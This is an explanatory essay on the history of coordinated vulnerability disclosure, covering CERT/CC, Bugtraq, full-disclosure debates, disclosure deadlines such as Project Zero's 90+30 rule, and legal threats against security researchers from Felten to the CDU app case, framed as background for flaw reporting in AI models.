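# Why independent security researchers abandon coordinated disclosure, and what that predicts for AI

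## What coordinated disclosure asks of the person who finds a flaw

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a security flaw tells the product's maker privately and publishes the details only once a fix exists or an agreed date has arrived. Most large software companies ask for this, and most researchers comply. Since the 1990s, however, some have refused to report privately, or have tried it and given up. The companies that build AI models now make much the same request of outsiders who find flaws in those models.

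A vulnerability is a weakness in software, hardware or configuration that an attacker can use. (It is less clear what counts as a flaw in an AI model.) A small example appears in *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (2026), a public warning from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and companies deal with flaws. Apple's file system can treat two file names as the same when one has "ß" where the other has "ss". Several programs compared names byte by byte and treated them as different, which let an attacker overwrite files the programs were supposed to protect.

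An exploit is code or a method that takes advantage of a flaw. A proof of concept is working code, or a transcript, that shows the flaw is real, and a patch is an update that removes it. The vendor is the company or volunteer project that makes the product. A zero-day is a flaw that someone other than the vendor knows about before a fix exists. An independent researcher looks for flaws but is neither employed by the vendor nor under contract to it.

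### Report it, publish it or keep it

According to CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), the finder must first decide whether to start the process at all. Finders may have ordinary reasons not to, such as being busy, not owning the code, or knowing that the product is near the end of its life. In *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, CERT/CC adds that it knows of no requirement for finders to report flaws to vendors. Non-disclosure means telling neither the vendor nor the public, and it includes selling the flaw to a buyer who keeps it secret.

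Full disclosure means publishing all the details of a flaw at once, with or without warning the vendor. According to Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010), supporters argue that attackers may already be using the flaw, so publication lets users defend themselves immediately and pushes the vendor to hurry. Supporters of coordinated disclosure argue that users are safer if the patch arrives before the details do. Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) takes this side, stating that in the company's experience the chance of an attack rises significantly once details are public. Neither company gave figures, and Google's security team admitted that there was no consensus on which policy protects users better.

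### One report from start to finish

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in software that a large company sells, without having been hired to look for it. At this stage, the vendor owes the researcher a set of published rules. The most recent official account of what those rules should contain is *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the US National Security Agency and cybersecurity bodies from Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. The agencies want vendors to open as much as possible to testing. They also want researchers to do only the minimum needed to confirm a flaw, without copying data or changing the system. That limit is reasonable, but a researcher who stops early has weaker proof to show.

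The process can go wrong even at this stage if the vendor decides that the researcher broke the rules. CERT/CC advises vendors to fix the flaw anyway and to remember that the researcher chose to report it. Safe harbor is a promise, by contract or law, not to sue, prosecute or ban a researcher who follows the stated rules.

Next, the researcher has to find someone to tell. CISA and its partners recommend that vendors put contact details in a standard file on their websites, called security.txt, and keep these reports away from customer support, where staff may overlook or leak them. If there is no contact address, CERT/CC considers it legitimate to publish, and observes that hard-to-reach vendors tend to become easier to reach after a flaw or two has been published without their involvement. When the researcher does make contact, they hand over the finding, usually with a proof of concept,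 and agree to keep quiet about it. If the vendor has a history of threatening people, the researcher can report anonymously or through an intermediary.

CISA and its partners suggest that vendors acknowledge a report within two or three business days. CERT/CC considers a vendor unresponsive after repeated attempts at contact and at least two weeks of silence, provided that the agreed publication date has passed or, if there was no date, that six weeks have passed since the vendor's last reply. The AI company Anthropic, which reports flaws in other people's software, said in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it would aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days without an answer to its first report, down from 30. A researcher with a day job and no written policy has to decide how long to wait.

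The vendor then triages the report, making a first decision on whether it is valid, how severe the flaw is and who must act. The researcher leaves this judgement to the vendor, with good reason, because the vendor knows its product better. But the vendor also pays for the repair, which is a good reason to doubt its decision. It may answer that the flaw is outside its scope, the list of products and kinds of flaw for which it accepts reports. CERT/CC thinks a vendor that can fix such a flaw usually should. The vendor may also answer that somebody else has already reported the flaw. CERT/CC tells vendors to treat a second report as a reason to hurry, because a flaw that two people have found independently is evidently not hard to find.

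The vendor may also decline to act, in which case CERT/CC considers the researcher's implied obligation over. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in other companies' products as well as Google's own, publishes the details in such cases under the label "WontFix". It treats a report that the vendor won't handle as a security flaw as an ordinary bug, which doesn't need to be kept secret. The team says vendors' triage has improved significantly in response.

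Severity is usually expressed as a number, often on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The number helps decide how soon engineers start work, so a report with a low rating can go unaddressed even if no one has rejected it. Writing for Project Zero in *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) makes a decent case against relying too heavily on severity, pointing out that it affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it.

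The longest wait is for the fix. Vendors have a reason to take their time. In Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), Katie Moussouris explained that even a 1% failure rate in testing could affect millions of customers. Meanwhile, the researcher may be answering questions and checking the proposed patch, typically unpaid, and CISA and its partners think a vendor should at least provide regular progress reports in return. Dates still slip. CERT/CC suggests giving more time to a vendor that cooperates and has a reasonable explanation, but sees no need to wait indefinitely for one that is making no progress. A vendor can also make a silent fix, which means fixing the flaw without mentioning it in the release notes. Fewer users then install the update, and there is no public record of the researcher's work.

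Credit may be the only thing the researcher gets. It is usually a name in the vendor's advisory, next to a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, the standard public identifier for a flaw. The vendor largely controls both the name and the number. CISA and its partners say only that vendors should "consider" acknowledging researchers, and they prefer that vendors assign the numbers for their own products.

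Payment depends on whether the vendor runs a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for accepted reports and usually sets conditions on publication. CERT/CC advises anyone who expects money to check before starting work. A vendor without a bounty is unlikely to create one halfway through a case, and inexperienced vendors sometimes mistake a question about payment for extortion. Some finders won't accept the conditions. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of the security firm VulnCheck rules out any programme that prohibits public disclosure. CISA and its partners advise vendors against blanket non-disclosure agreements.

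Ideally, the details come out when the vendor releases the update, and the researcher gives up the right to choose the date. Until then, everyone who knows about the flaw is under an embargo, an agreement to stay silent until a set time. If the news leaks or attackers start using the flaw, CERT/CC considers the embargo over and wants all parties to publish whatever advice they have.

### A date fixed in advance: the 90+30 rule

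To avoid disputes over timing, some finders set a disclosure deadline, a date on which they will publish whether or not a fix exists. The best-known version is the 90+30 rule that Project Zero followed from 2021 until November 2026. The vendor had 90 days from the report to release a patch. If it did, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the patch, to give users time to install it.

In Project Zero's own examples, it published the details of a flaw 30 days after the vendor patched it, so a patch on day 47 led to publication on day 77, and a patch on day 83 to publication on day 113. If the vendor had released nothing by day 90, Project Zero published that day, with the vendor's users still exposed. A vendor that could release a patch within a further 14 days could ask for a grace period, and Project Zero then published on day 120.

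So the extra 30 days were a reward for patching on time as well as a precaution. A vendor that patched on day 90 got secrecy until day 120, while one that missed the deadline without a grace period got no further secrecy. The fixed schedule put pressure on vendors without anyone at Project Zero having to lose patience first. In November 2026, as AI sped up the discovery of flaws, the team dropped the extra 30 days and began disclosing flaws at 90 days, whether or not they had been fixed. Under the new rule, both of the patched flaws in the example would become public on day 90.

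### What a coordinator can do

A researcher who would rather not handle all this alone can turn to a coordinator, a third party that passes on the report and helps the two sides agree on a fix and a date. CERT/CC has done this work since 1988. CERT/CC (2000) announced that from October of that year it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, except in unusual circumstances. CERT/CC's current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* includes the same rule and a commitment to credit the reporter. CISA also coordinates cases, and in September 2026 it moved from a platform hosted by CERT/CC to its own (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*).

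CERT/CC turns down reports with low severity scores, reports without strong evidence, and sometimes good reports that it has no time for. Flaws in software with few users score low under its method. Small and new vendors often don't know how to receive a report, so the researchers who most need a go-between may be the most likely to be turned down.

### One threat, put away

Before publication, the researcher can put pressure on the vendor only by threatening to publish. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher is expected to suspend that threat in exchange for promises of a reply, a fix, credit in the advisory and perhaps some money. The researcher can enforce hardly any of these promises, because there is normally no contract and the guide from CISA and its partners is only advice. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires vendors to have a disclosure policy, but it does not give an individual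 researcher a claim to credit or payment.

The order of events makes this worse, because the researcher hands over the flaw at the start and the vendor gives credit or money later, if at all. Once the patch is out, the threat to publish is worth very little, so a researcher who then falls out with the vendor over either has nothing left to withhold. Carrying out the threat earlier exposes users who have done nothing wrong, and CERT/CC warns that vendors will probably be less willing to cooperate with that researcher in future.

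Reporters have some leverage over vendors, though. CERT/CC reminds vendors that an embargo is a courtesy from the reporter unless the parties have signed a binding agreement, and it tells reporters that they own the information and may publish whenever they like. A vendor that ignores a report therefore risks having the flaw made public. In CERT/CC's experience, people who see no proper route to publication often feel they have no choice but to go public to make the vendor act, which is roughly how the norm arose in the 1990s. CERT/CC is well placed to observe this as a go-between, but its account doesn't establish how many researchers feel this way.

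A deadline reduces the vendor's advantage somewhat, but it works better for some researchers than others. Project Zero, which has Google behind it, can present its 90-day deadline as a policy. A vendor may well take the same deadline as a threat when it comes from a lone researcher.

### The trouble with "responsible"

For years the usual name for coordinated disclosure was "responsible disclosure". In July 2010 Google's security team objected that the name implied anyone who declined to follow the process was behaving badly. Vendors were invoking it to delay fixes, sometimes for years, while attackers found the same flaws. The team argued that leaving a flaw open that long could itself be irresponsible, and proposed 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for fixing a critical flaw in widely used software.

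Microsoft dropped the word "responsible" the same month. Moussouris wrote that it was too subjective, and noted that it had already been removed from the title of an international standard on the subject. "Coordinated" was meant to describe the process without judging anyone.

It is doubtful that much changed besides the name. Microsoft conceded in its announcement that the new approach was not a huge departure from the old one. The main addition was that the finder and the vendor could release details before a patch if attacks were already under way. Google had wanted finders to set dates, but Microsoft still asked them to be flexible.

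The older term, "responsible disclosure", is still in use. Fox (2026) used it in the title of a post for the software company Red Hat, *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*. Microsoft, which had retired the term, returned to it in May 2026 after the details of six zero-days appeared in public without warning. Its security team wrote in *A shared responsibility* that the six "were not responsibly disclosed".

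## 1993 to 2002: publication as an answer to silent vendors

In 1993, when private reporting was normal practice, administrators of Unix systems, which ran much of the early internet, were already complaining that vendors used private reports to put off fixes. Google made the same complaint in 2010. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001) wrote in the newsletter *Crypto-Gram* that people who found a flaw would quietly tell the vendor or CERT/CC, which checked the report, alerted the vendors and published the details once a fix was available. Vendors could therefore avoid publication by not producing a fix, and by Schneier's account many flaws stayed open for years. Schneier was an advocate writing years afterwards, but messages from the time support much of his account.

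### Reports that led nowhere

In July 1993 Barry Shein told CERT/CC how intruders were recording other people's login sessions on Unix networks. Seven months later, after CERT/CC had issued an advisory, Shein wrote that little had happened in the meantime, except that "tens of thousands" of sites had been broken into. Hawkinson (1994) replied that intruders had used the same method at Hawkinson's site in October 1993. The site had announced this publicly, against CERT/CC's recommendations, and then heard from many other administrators with the same problem.

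Hawkinson also pointed readers to Bugtraq, a mailing list that Scott Chasin had started in late 1993. Its charter called for "detailed" discussion of Unix security holes, including how to exploit and fix them. Rauch, a founder of SecurityFocus, which later ran Bugtraq, writes in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* (1999) that such details had previously stayed on closed lists of "so-called security experts" or in academic papers. Anyone could join Bugtraq or request its archive.

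In April 1994 subscribers argued about whether CERT/CC was worth reporting to. One of them, der Mouse (1994), complained that its advisories named a faulty program and listed the vendors with patches, which was useless to anyone running another version. Corey (1994), in *Pro Disclosure*, gave the example of an advisory that amounted to telling administrators there was a problem with a program and nobody should be allowed to use it. Corey contrasted this with a long-known flaw in the mail program sendmail, which the program's maintainers fixed very quickly once somebody posted instructions for exploiting it.

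Todd (1994) had already given up on CERT/CC, writing that it seemed content to pass the word secretly to vendors, so "we don't bother reporting to CERT anymore". Todd added that CERT/CC could learn about flaws from Bugtraq like everyone else. In a second message, Todd explained that once many attackers were using a flaw, far more people needed the details to work on fixes. Todd hoped that the usual time from discovery to widespread repair would fall from years to months, or even weeks.

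CERT/CC had defenders on the list. Vixie (1994) agreed that the details came out too late, but saw no way of giving them only to "the good guys". If CERT/CC told the vendors about a flaw before everybody knew about it, it had done some good. This defence is fair as long as the vendors then act on the warning.

Sometimes vendors never heard about a flaw that had been reported. On 1 June 1994 Liudvikas Bukys of the University of Rochester told Sun Microsystems and CERT/CC about a flaw in a program that answers email while the user is away, and suggested warning every Unix vendor. Bukys (1997) says in *SNI-18 pre-discovered in June 1994* that this never happened. A security firm published the same flaw on 1 September 1997. This is a clear early case of rediscovery, in which a second party finds a flaw without having been told of it.

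Other complaints were about much shorter delays. In May 1995 a group called 8lgm announced a flaw in sendmail but withheld the exploit, giving it to CERT/CC to pass on to vendors. Two weeks after opening a support call, a Sun customer wrote angrily to the company and to Bugtraq (Cowley (1995), in *[8lgm]-Advisory-17.UNIX.sendmail and Sun's lack of urgency*). Cowley had heard that someone in Sun's security department was refusing to give the exploit to the engineer responsible for sendmail, and concluded that giving Sun time was a waste of effort and that only immediate publication would make it act. Cowley objected more to the fact that nobody appeared to be working on the problem than to the wait, which was short by the standards of later disclosure policies.

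### The case for publishing everything

Supporters of full disclosure thought it unsafe to assume that the person reporting a flaw was the first to find it. Rauch wrote that attackers often had exploits for months or years before the vendor heard of the flaw, and that exploits also surfaced while vendors were still preparing patches. On this view, users are better off knowing about a flaw even if they can't patch it, because they can find a workaround or switch the program off.

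Users also needed the details to defend themselves. In August 2001, Elias Levy, Bugtraq's long-time moderator, argued that without details only the vendor could write a countermeasure or check that its patch worked, and the makers of security scanners couldn't program their products to recognise an attack (Levy, 2001). He also asked critics of full disclosure what users should do if the vendor wouldn't cooperate or had gone out of business. Giving the information only to qualified people would mean that somebody had to decide who was qualified, and Levy doubted that a closed group could keep a secret. In *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil* (2001), he listed exploits that had leaked from smaller groups and noted that an attacker with a business name and a post office box could buy early warnings from CERT/CC's Internet Security Alliance for $2,500 a year.

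Finally, supporters believed that vendors fixed flaws only when publicity forced them to. Schneier argued that a vendor could deny a vague report, and could dismiss a precise one as "theoretical" unless it came with working code. He measured the harm from a flaw by its "window of exposure", the area under a graph of danger against time. Publication increases the danger, and an easy attack tool increases it much more, but a quick fix ends it sooner. Full disclosure is therefore worthwhile if getting a fix sooner prevents more harm than publication adds while users wait. Schneier was sure that it did, but gave no figures.

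Few of these people wanted to surprise vendors. Rauch wrote that Bugtraq always encouraged its posters to notify the vendor first, and that many did. Schneier wanted researchers to give vendors a few weeks' notice and then publish on the date they had set. He thought it irresponsible, possibly criminal, to distribute easy-to-use exploits. In practice, it was hard to separate attack tools from tools for administrators. Schneier's example was L0phtCrack, a password-breaking program from the hacker group L0pht, which began as an attacker's tool and was later sold to network administrators.

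Gene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, thought the evidence that publication worked was poor. Spafford (1994) told Bugtraq that two or three cases prove nothing, and that a patch released after publication was not necessarily caused by it. He suggested that vendors might be slow because of mistakes and overwork, and thought too few people were asking how to encourage them and too many preferred "extortion". He also said that all the exploit scripts he could recall seeing in the previous 18 months, including those captured from intruders, had come from Bugtraq.

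Spafford's objection applies to the later claims too. Rauch credited open discussion with cutting new exploits for buffer overruns, in which a program accepts more data than it has room for, from ten a week to "a trickle". Rauch gave no source, and a worm called Code Red spread through a buffer overrun less than two years later. Schneier claimed that full disclosure had turned an industry that ignored security into one that fixed flaws quickly. That claim rests on the order of events, though the change at least went in the direction supporters had predicted. The cases from the 1990s are fairly good evidence that private reports could fail, but weaker evidence that publishing would have protected more people.

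### Culp and the worms of 2001

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without help from a user. In October 2001 Scott Culp, the manager of Microsoft's security response centre, blamed full disclosure for helping five worms: Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda. Culp (2001) pointed out in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* that somebody had published step-by-step instructions for exploiting the flaws they all used. The worms used the published techniques, and in some cases the same file names and code.

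Culp disputed each of the supporters' claims. He argued that an administrator protects a system by installing a patch or changing a setting, and no more needs to know how the flaw works than a person taking an aspirin needs to know how to cause a headache. He said publication did not frighten users into acting either, since few had installed the patches, some of which had been available for as long as a year. And if openness about flaws led to attacks, vendors would become less open. Culp still wanted researchers to discuss flaws. He thought they should tell the vendor, work with it on a patch, and then publish which products were affected, what an attacker could do and how to stay safe, but not how to carry out the attack.

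The dispute over Code Red had begun two months before the essay. The security firm eEye had found the flaw in Microsoft's web server that the worm exploited. Smith (2001), in *Can we afford full disclosure of security holes?*, accused eEye of making the worm possible by publishing full details of the flaw. One research company had estimated the cleanup cost at $2 billion. Smith thought this was hype, but noted that even 1% of that would be $20 million.

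But eEye told Microsoft about the flaw in May 2001 and waited for the patch on 18 June before publishing, according to PCWorld's *Motives of Code Red Bug Hunters Questioned*. This was the timing Culp was asking for, so the argument was over how much to publish once a patch existed.

It is also unclear whether eEye's details helped create Code Red. Maiffret (2001), an eEye employee and so hardly neutral, replied that the worm was an almost identical copy of one from April, which had used a different, unpublished flaw that Microsoft had patched silently. Levy gave the same history and added that Code Red attacked the new flaw by a more sophisticated method than the one eEye described. Levy thought the announcement did trigger the worm, but that Microsoft's own advisory could have done so just as easily. Maiffret explained that attackers could compare the patched files with the old ones to work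 out what had changed.

This doesn't clear full disclosure altogether. Maiffret mentioned that a programmer called hsj had published a working exploit for the same flaw, better than anything in eEye's advisory. Culp objected to exactly this sort of publication, although Maiffret did not say that the worm's author had used hsj's exploit. Culp's point about identical code in other worms is harder to answer, and Schneier accepted that published exploits were used in break-ins. Levy had conceded in August that detailed disclosure hurts people who don't keep up with security, at least in the short term, but he doubted that those who do would give up its benefits to protect those who don't.

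Culp's case is strongest against publishing ready-made attack code for a flaw that already has a patch. It is much weaker for someone in Bukys's position, whose report had produced no result. All the worms in the essay used flaws that vendors had already fixed, so they don't show what to do when a vendor won't fix one. Schneier observed that Culp had asked researchers for silence without promising prompt repairs. The Linux developer Alan Cox told The Register (2001) that disclosure was right when a vendor was unresponsive or attackers already knew of the flaw, because "just waiting for vendors sadly doesn't work".

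### Five working days

By then some researchers had put their terms in writing. On 12 June 2000 a hacker known as rain forest puppy announced a personal policy on Bugtraq, *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (2000), and invited others to use it. Vendors had been complaining that they "were never given a chance", or that researchers had broken an unwritten rule about notice. The first version allowed two days for initial contact and then a five-day wait. After more than 400 suggestions, *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (rain forest puppy, 2000) replaced this in October with a single period of five working days, counted by the researcher's calendar.

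The vendor had five working days to reply after the researcher emailed it. If it did not reply, the researcher "should" publish. If it did, the researcher could choose to wait, and was encouraged to when the vendor gave workable reasons. The researcher was also expected to help the vendor reproduce the flaw. In return, the vendor had to send a progress report at least every five working days without being asked. If it took longer than that, the researcher "may choose" to publish, which is weaker than the "should" used for a vendor that had never replied.

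RFPolicy did not require the vendor to fix the flaw within five days or by any other deadline. Researchers were only expected to give a cooperative vendor the time it needed "within fair reason". The policy encouraged joint publication, and it allowed the researcher to publish if the vendor released a patch or a third party disclosed the flaw. It strongly discouraged payment, which might look like extortion, and treated credit as the researcher's proper compensation. If a vendor failed to give credit, the researcher might refuse to follow the policy next time. Rain forest puppy told vendors who wanted more than five days that they were not strictly entitled to any time.

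### Forty-five days

CERT/CC's 45-day rule came out the same month. *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000) announced it to Bugtraq on 3 October, and it took effect on 9 October. The rule met the main complaint of 1994, since CERT/CC would no longer wait indefinitely for a patch. In accompanying answers, CERT/CC said that 45 days could be a tough deadline for a large organisation and that a shorter one wouldn't realistically help. It might publish sooner if attackers were already using the flaw, and later if the fix required changes to a standard or to the core of an operating system. It would warn vendors before publishing and include their objections in its advisories on serious flaws.

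CERT/CC still refused to distribute exploits, arguing that they harmed many more people than they helped. So the critics on Bugtraq got their deadline, but not the working code that Schneier considered necessary to make vendors take a report seriously.

### Thirty days, with reasons

The most detailed of the early bargains was an attempt at a general standard. It grew out of discussions at a Microsoft conference in November 2001, according to eWeek's *Security Proposal in Jeopardy*. In February 2002, Steve Christey of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and Chris Wysopal of the security firm @stake submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. Wysopal had belonged to L0pht under the name Weld Pond, and rain forest puppy had thanked him under that name for help with the first RFPolicy.

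*Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002) required a vendor to acknowledge a report within 7 days. The first reply could be automatic, but a person should respond within 10 days. The vendor should then send updates every 7 days, unless the two sides agreed on less frequent ones, and try to fix the flaw within 30 days of the report. If it couldn't, it had to give specific reasons. The researcher should allow more time to a vendor acting in good faith, and bring in a coordinator if the vendor was unresponsive or disputed the finding. If the vendor exceeded the time allowed, the researcher should work with the coordinator to announce the flaw.

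Once a fix was out, the vendor could ask the researcher to withhold details that might help an attacker for up to 30 more days. Schneier had reported in November that Microsoft was proposing a secrecy period of the same length. Credit was required for a researcher who had followed the process and optional for one who hadn't. IETF documents use "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. In the terms between researcher and vendor, every "must" applied to the vendor or the coordinator, and the researcher had only recommendations to follow.

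The three sets of terms differ most when a vendor replies but is slow to fix the flaw. Suppose a vendor answers every message but still has no patch after two months. A researcher following RFPolicy would probably still be waiting, as would one following the IETF draft if the vendor had good reasons for the delay. If the vendor had never answered, the RFPolicy researcher would have published after a week, and the one following the draft could have published with a coordinator's help after 30 days. CERT/CC would normally have published on day 45 in both cases. Only the two sets of terms that researchers helped to write made the researcher's silence depend on the vendor's replies. Christey (2002) defended the draft on Bugtraq in August, noting that it specifically allowed publication when a vendor was not responsive enough. Christey also admitted that there were no good statistics on how long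 vendors needed, so the 30 days were largely a guess.

The draft never became a standard. Critics attacked its definition of "responsible", but Christey and Wysopal withdrew it because, as Christey explained that December, many people in the IETF's security group doubted that an organisation for technical protocols should set rules for "human practices". The IETF's record of the draft shows a single version, posted on 15 February 2002 and marked as expired on 10 October.

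## 2001 to 2022: legal threats against researchers

While researchers and vendors argued over deadlines, some companies began to answer reports of flaws with letters from lawyers. These companies relied mainly on four kinds of law, none written to stop people from reporting flaws.

### Four kinds of law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US law against hacking. It forbids accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding one's authorization, and it allows private lawsuits as well as prosecution. It is a particular risk for researchers who probe a company's website or online service, because the computers belong to someone else.

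Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998, bans bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works and supplying tools for doing so. Congress meant to protect music and films, but software is copyrighted too, so the ban can apply to researchers who break the encryption on a device's software to inspect it or publish code for doing so.

Trade secret law forbids obtaining or revealing a company's valuable secrets by improper means, so it can apply to someone who publishes how a product works inside. In *An Insider's View of 'Ciscogate'*, the lawyer Jennifer Granick (2005) explains that reverse engineering (taking a product apart to see how it works) is not improper in itself under California law.

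Many software licences, terms of service and non-disclosure agreements prohibit reverse engineering or publication. Breaching a contract is usually a minor matter, but Granick notes that some US courts had treated breaking a licence or a website's terms as exceeding authorization under the CFAA, which could make the breach a crime.

### Felten and the music industry, 2001

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a music industry group, invited the public to try to defeat several technologies for preventing copying. A team led by Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, succeeded, and a workshop accepted its paper for April 2001. Felten sent the paper to Verance, which made one of the technologies, on 31 March. Verance replied with a threat six days later, according to EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions about Felten & USENIX v. RIAA Legal Case*. (The Electronic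 Frontier Foundation, or EFF, is a digital rights group whose lawyers represented Felten.)

SDMI's secretary then wrote to Felten on 9 April, copying the workshop's chair and Princeton's general counsel. Oppenheim (2001), in *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter (April 9, 2001)*, argued that the contest's click-through agreement had allowed participants to attack the samples but not to publish what they learned, so publication could lead to action under the DMCA. Oppenheim accepted that the team's motives appeared to be scientific, but urged it to withdraw the paper and have the workshop's copies destroyed.

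The team withdrew the paper the day before the scheduled presentation. The website Cryptome had already posted it, along with the letter, by 20 April (Farber, 2001, *SDMI demands Princeton prof "destroy" paper about vulnerability*). The New York Times covered the threat that month. The music industry's threat kept the paper out of one workshop but drew far more attention to it than the workshop would have.

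In June the EFF asked a federal court to rule that publication was lawful. The industry promised not to sue, and the team presented the paper in August. The court dismissed the case in November, and the team decided not to appeal, relying on assurances from the government and the industry. Felten would have preferred "an enforceable court ruling", according to EFF's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002). The case set no precedent that the next researcher to get such a letter could cite.

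### Hewlett-Packard and SnoSoft, 2002

In April 2002 a small research group called SnoSoft told Hewlett-Packard (HP) that it had found 22 flaws in Tru64, HP's version of Unix. SnoSoft hoped HP would hire it to look for more. SnoSoft's co-founder Adriel Desautels said HP took this as extortion, and he admitted that SnoSoft had explained its intentions badly (Zetter, 2002, *HP, Bug-Hunters Declare Truce*). With CERT/CC as go-between, SnoSoft agreed to wait 45 days, and later 55, before publishing.

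On 19 July, before the wait was over, a SnoSoft associate known as Phased posted an exploit for Tru64 on Bugtraq without the group's permission. An HP vice president wrote to SnoSoft citing the DMCA and the CFAA, and warned of fines of up to $500,000 and five years in prison. McCullagh (2002) reported in *Security warning draws DMCA threat* that this appeared to be the first time anyone had used the DMCA against research on computer security, as opposed to copy protection.

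SnoSoft had the exploit taken down from the site that hosted it. But a Bugtraq reader called Glenn noticed that McCullagh's article linked to exploit code in three places. HP's own employees and outside researchers complained to its chief executive, and within days HP backed down and promised not to use the DMCA to stifle research. SnoSoft's website had been getting about 1,500 hits a week, but Desautels said it got nearly a million in the week after news of the threat broke.

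The threat also led some researchers at the Black Hat security conference that week to say they would post future findings on public forums instead of offering them to vendors. Desautels, however, said SnoSoft would report flaws through CERT/CC in future.

### Michael Lynn and Cisco, 2005

Internet Security Systems (ISS) asked its employee Michael Lynn to reverse-engineer a Cisco router, and he found a way for an attacker to take control of one remotely. By July 2005 Cisco had fixed the flaw, but Lynn thought it had done far too little to persuade customers to upgrade. Cisco and ISS at first approved a talk about the flaw at the Black Hat conference, then withdrew their approval. Cisco had the slides torn out of thousands of conference books. Lynn resigned from ISS and gave the talk anyway.

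The two companies sued Lynn and Black Hat the same day. They claimed copyright in Lynn's slides and in the fragments of Cisco's code they contained. They also accused Lynn of breaking a non-disclosure agreement with ISS and of taking Cisco's trade secrets. The trade secret claim seemed to depend on Cisco's licence, which prohibited reverse engineering. Granick, who was Lynn's lawyer and openly partisan, argued that violating such a licence was a breach of contract but not an improper way of learning a secret.

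No judge considered the argument, because Lynn settled within 24 hours and agreed not to distribute the material further. Granick explained that nobody wants to fight a rich corporation in court if they can avoid it, even if its case is weak.

The settlement silenced Lynn, but copies of his slides stayed online. Schneier linked to more than a dozen, though ISS's lawyers had forced some sites to remove them. The talk had also prompted action before the companies sued. Black Hat's founder, Jeff Moss, recalled that people in the audience had phoned their IT departments during the talk and told them to patch their routers at once (Zetter, 2005, *Black Hat Organizer Unbowed*).

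### The Boston subway, 2008

In August 2008 three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) planned to speak at DEF CON, a hacker conference, about Boston's subway fares. They had found that an inexpensive magnetic stripe writer could put up to $655.36 of credit on a paper ticket, according to The Tech (2008), MIT's student newspaper. Before the conference, an official of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA) asked the students only for a summary of their work by 18 August, a week after the conference, according to a filing in *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority v. Anderson et al.*

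The MBTA then sued. According to the Digital Media Law Project, the agency wanted the court, among other things, to forbid the students from stating publicly that the system's security "has been compromised". On Saturday 9 August, the day before the scheduled talk, a judge temporarily barred the students from giving out information that would help others evade fares, and they did not give the talk.

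The MBTA stretched a CFAA provision about transmitting a harmful "program, information, code, or command" to cover conference slides, which the students' lawyers said were none of these things. On 19 August a second judge found the MBTA unlikely to win on this claim, lifted the order and refused to silence the students for another five months. Only the day before, the MBTA had admitted that its tickets had flaws and estimated that repairs would take five months (EFF). The MBTA had prevented the talk, but it had also made the students' documents available to anyone by putting them in the public court record, as *Judge lifts gag order against those MIT students* (adamg, 2008) pointed out.

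### A German party's campaign app, 2021

In May 2021 the software developer Lilith Wittmann found that a canvassing app used by Germany's Christian Democratic Union (CDU) exposed personal data about campaign workers and voters. Wittmann told the party and the authorities, and published the findings after the party had taken the app offline. The party filed a criminal complaint anyway. When Wittmann made the complaint public in August, the party apologised and withdrew it, and prosecutors later closed the case because the data had not been properly protected.

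The complaint put an app that was already offline back in the news weeks before a national election. In response, the Chaos Computer Club, Germany's best-known association of hackers, announced that it would no longer tell the CDU about flaws in its systems.

### The threats that worked

All five threats attracted more publicity than they prevented. But these cases are famous partly because the threats failed to keep them quiet. If a researcher gives in to the first letter and tells nobody, journalists have nothing to report.

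The public lists of legal threats have the same weakness. A researcher called Jericho started one on the website Attrition in 2009, according to The Daily Swig's *Public timeline of incidents aims to further conversation surrounding security research*. When the list had 23 entries, *Legal Threats to Security Research*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, doubted that so few threats could have been made since 2000, given the thousands of flaws reported each year. Attrition closed its list in May 2021 in favour of *Research Threats*, which the advocacy project disclose.io maintains with help from volunteers. *Research Threats* listed 75 incidents by July 2026.

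*Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) reports an anonymous survey of 110 vulnerability researchers, 24 of whom (22%) had received legal threats. That is about a third of the number of incidents disclose.io had listed nine years later, which gives an idea of how many are missing from its list.

### Asking 75 companies for permission

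Gamero-Garrido and colleagues wanted to settle a dispute over whether there was evidence that section 1201 was stopping research. The Business Software Alliance, a software trade group, had opposed an exemption from the law, arguing that there was very little such evidence and that almost all software companies already had processes for working with outsiders.

To test the second claim, the team recruited two professors and two independent researchers with established reputations. Three other researchers were willing to take part but withdrew, two of them because they feared companies would retaliate. The remaining four wrote to 75 makers of consumer electronics and software, asking each for permission to test one product. About half of the requests mentioned the DMCA, but mentioning it made no significant difference to the outcome.

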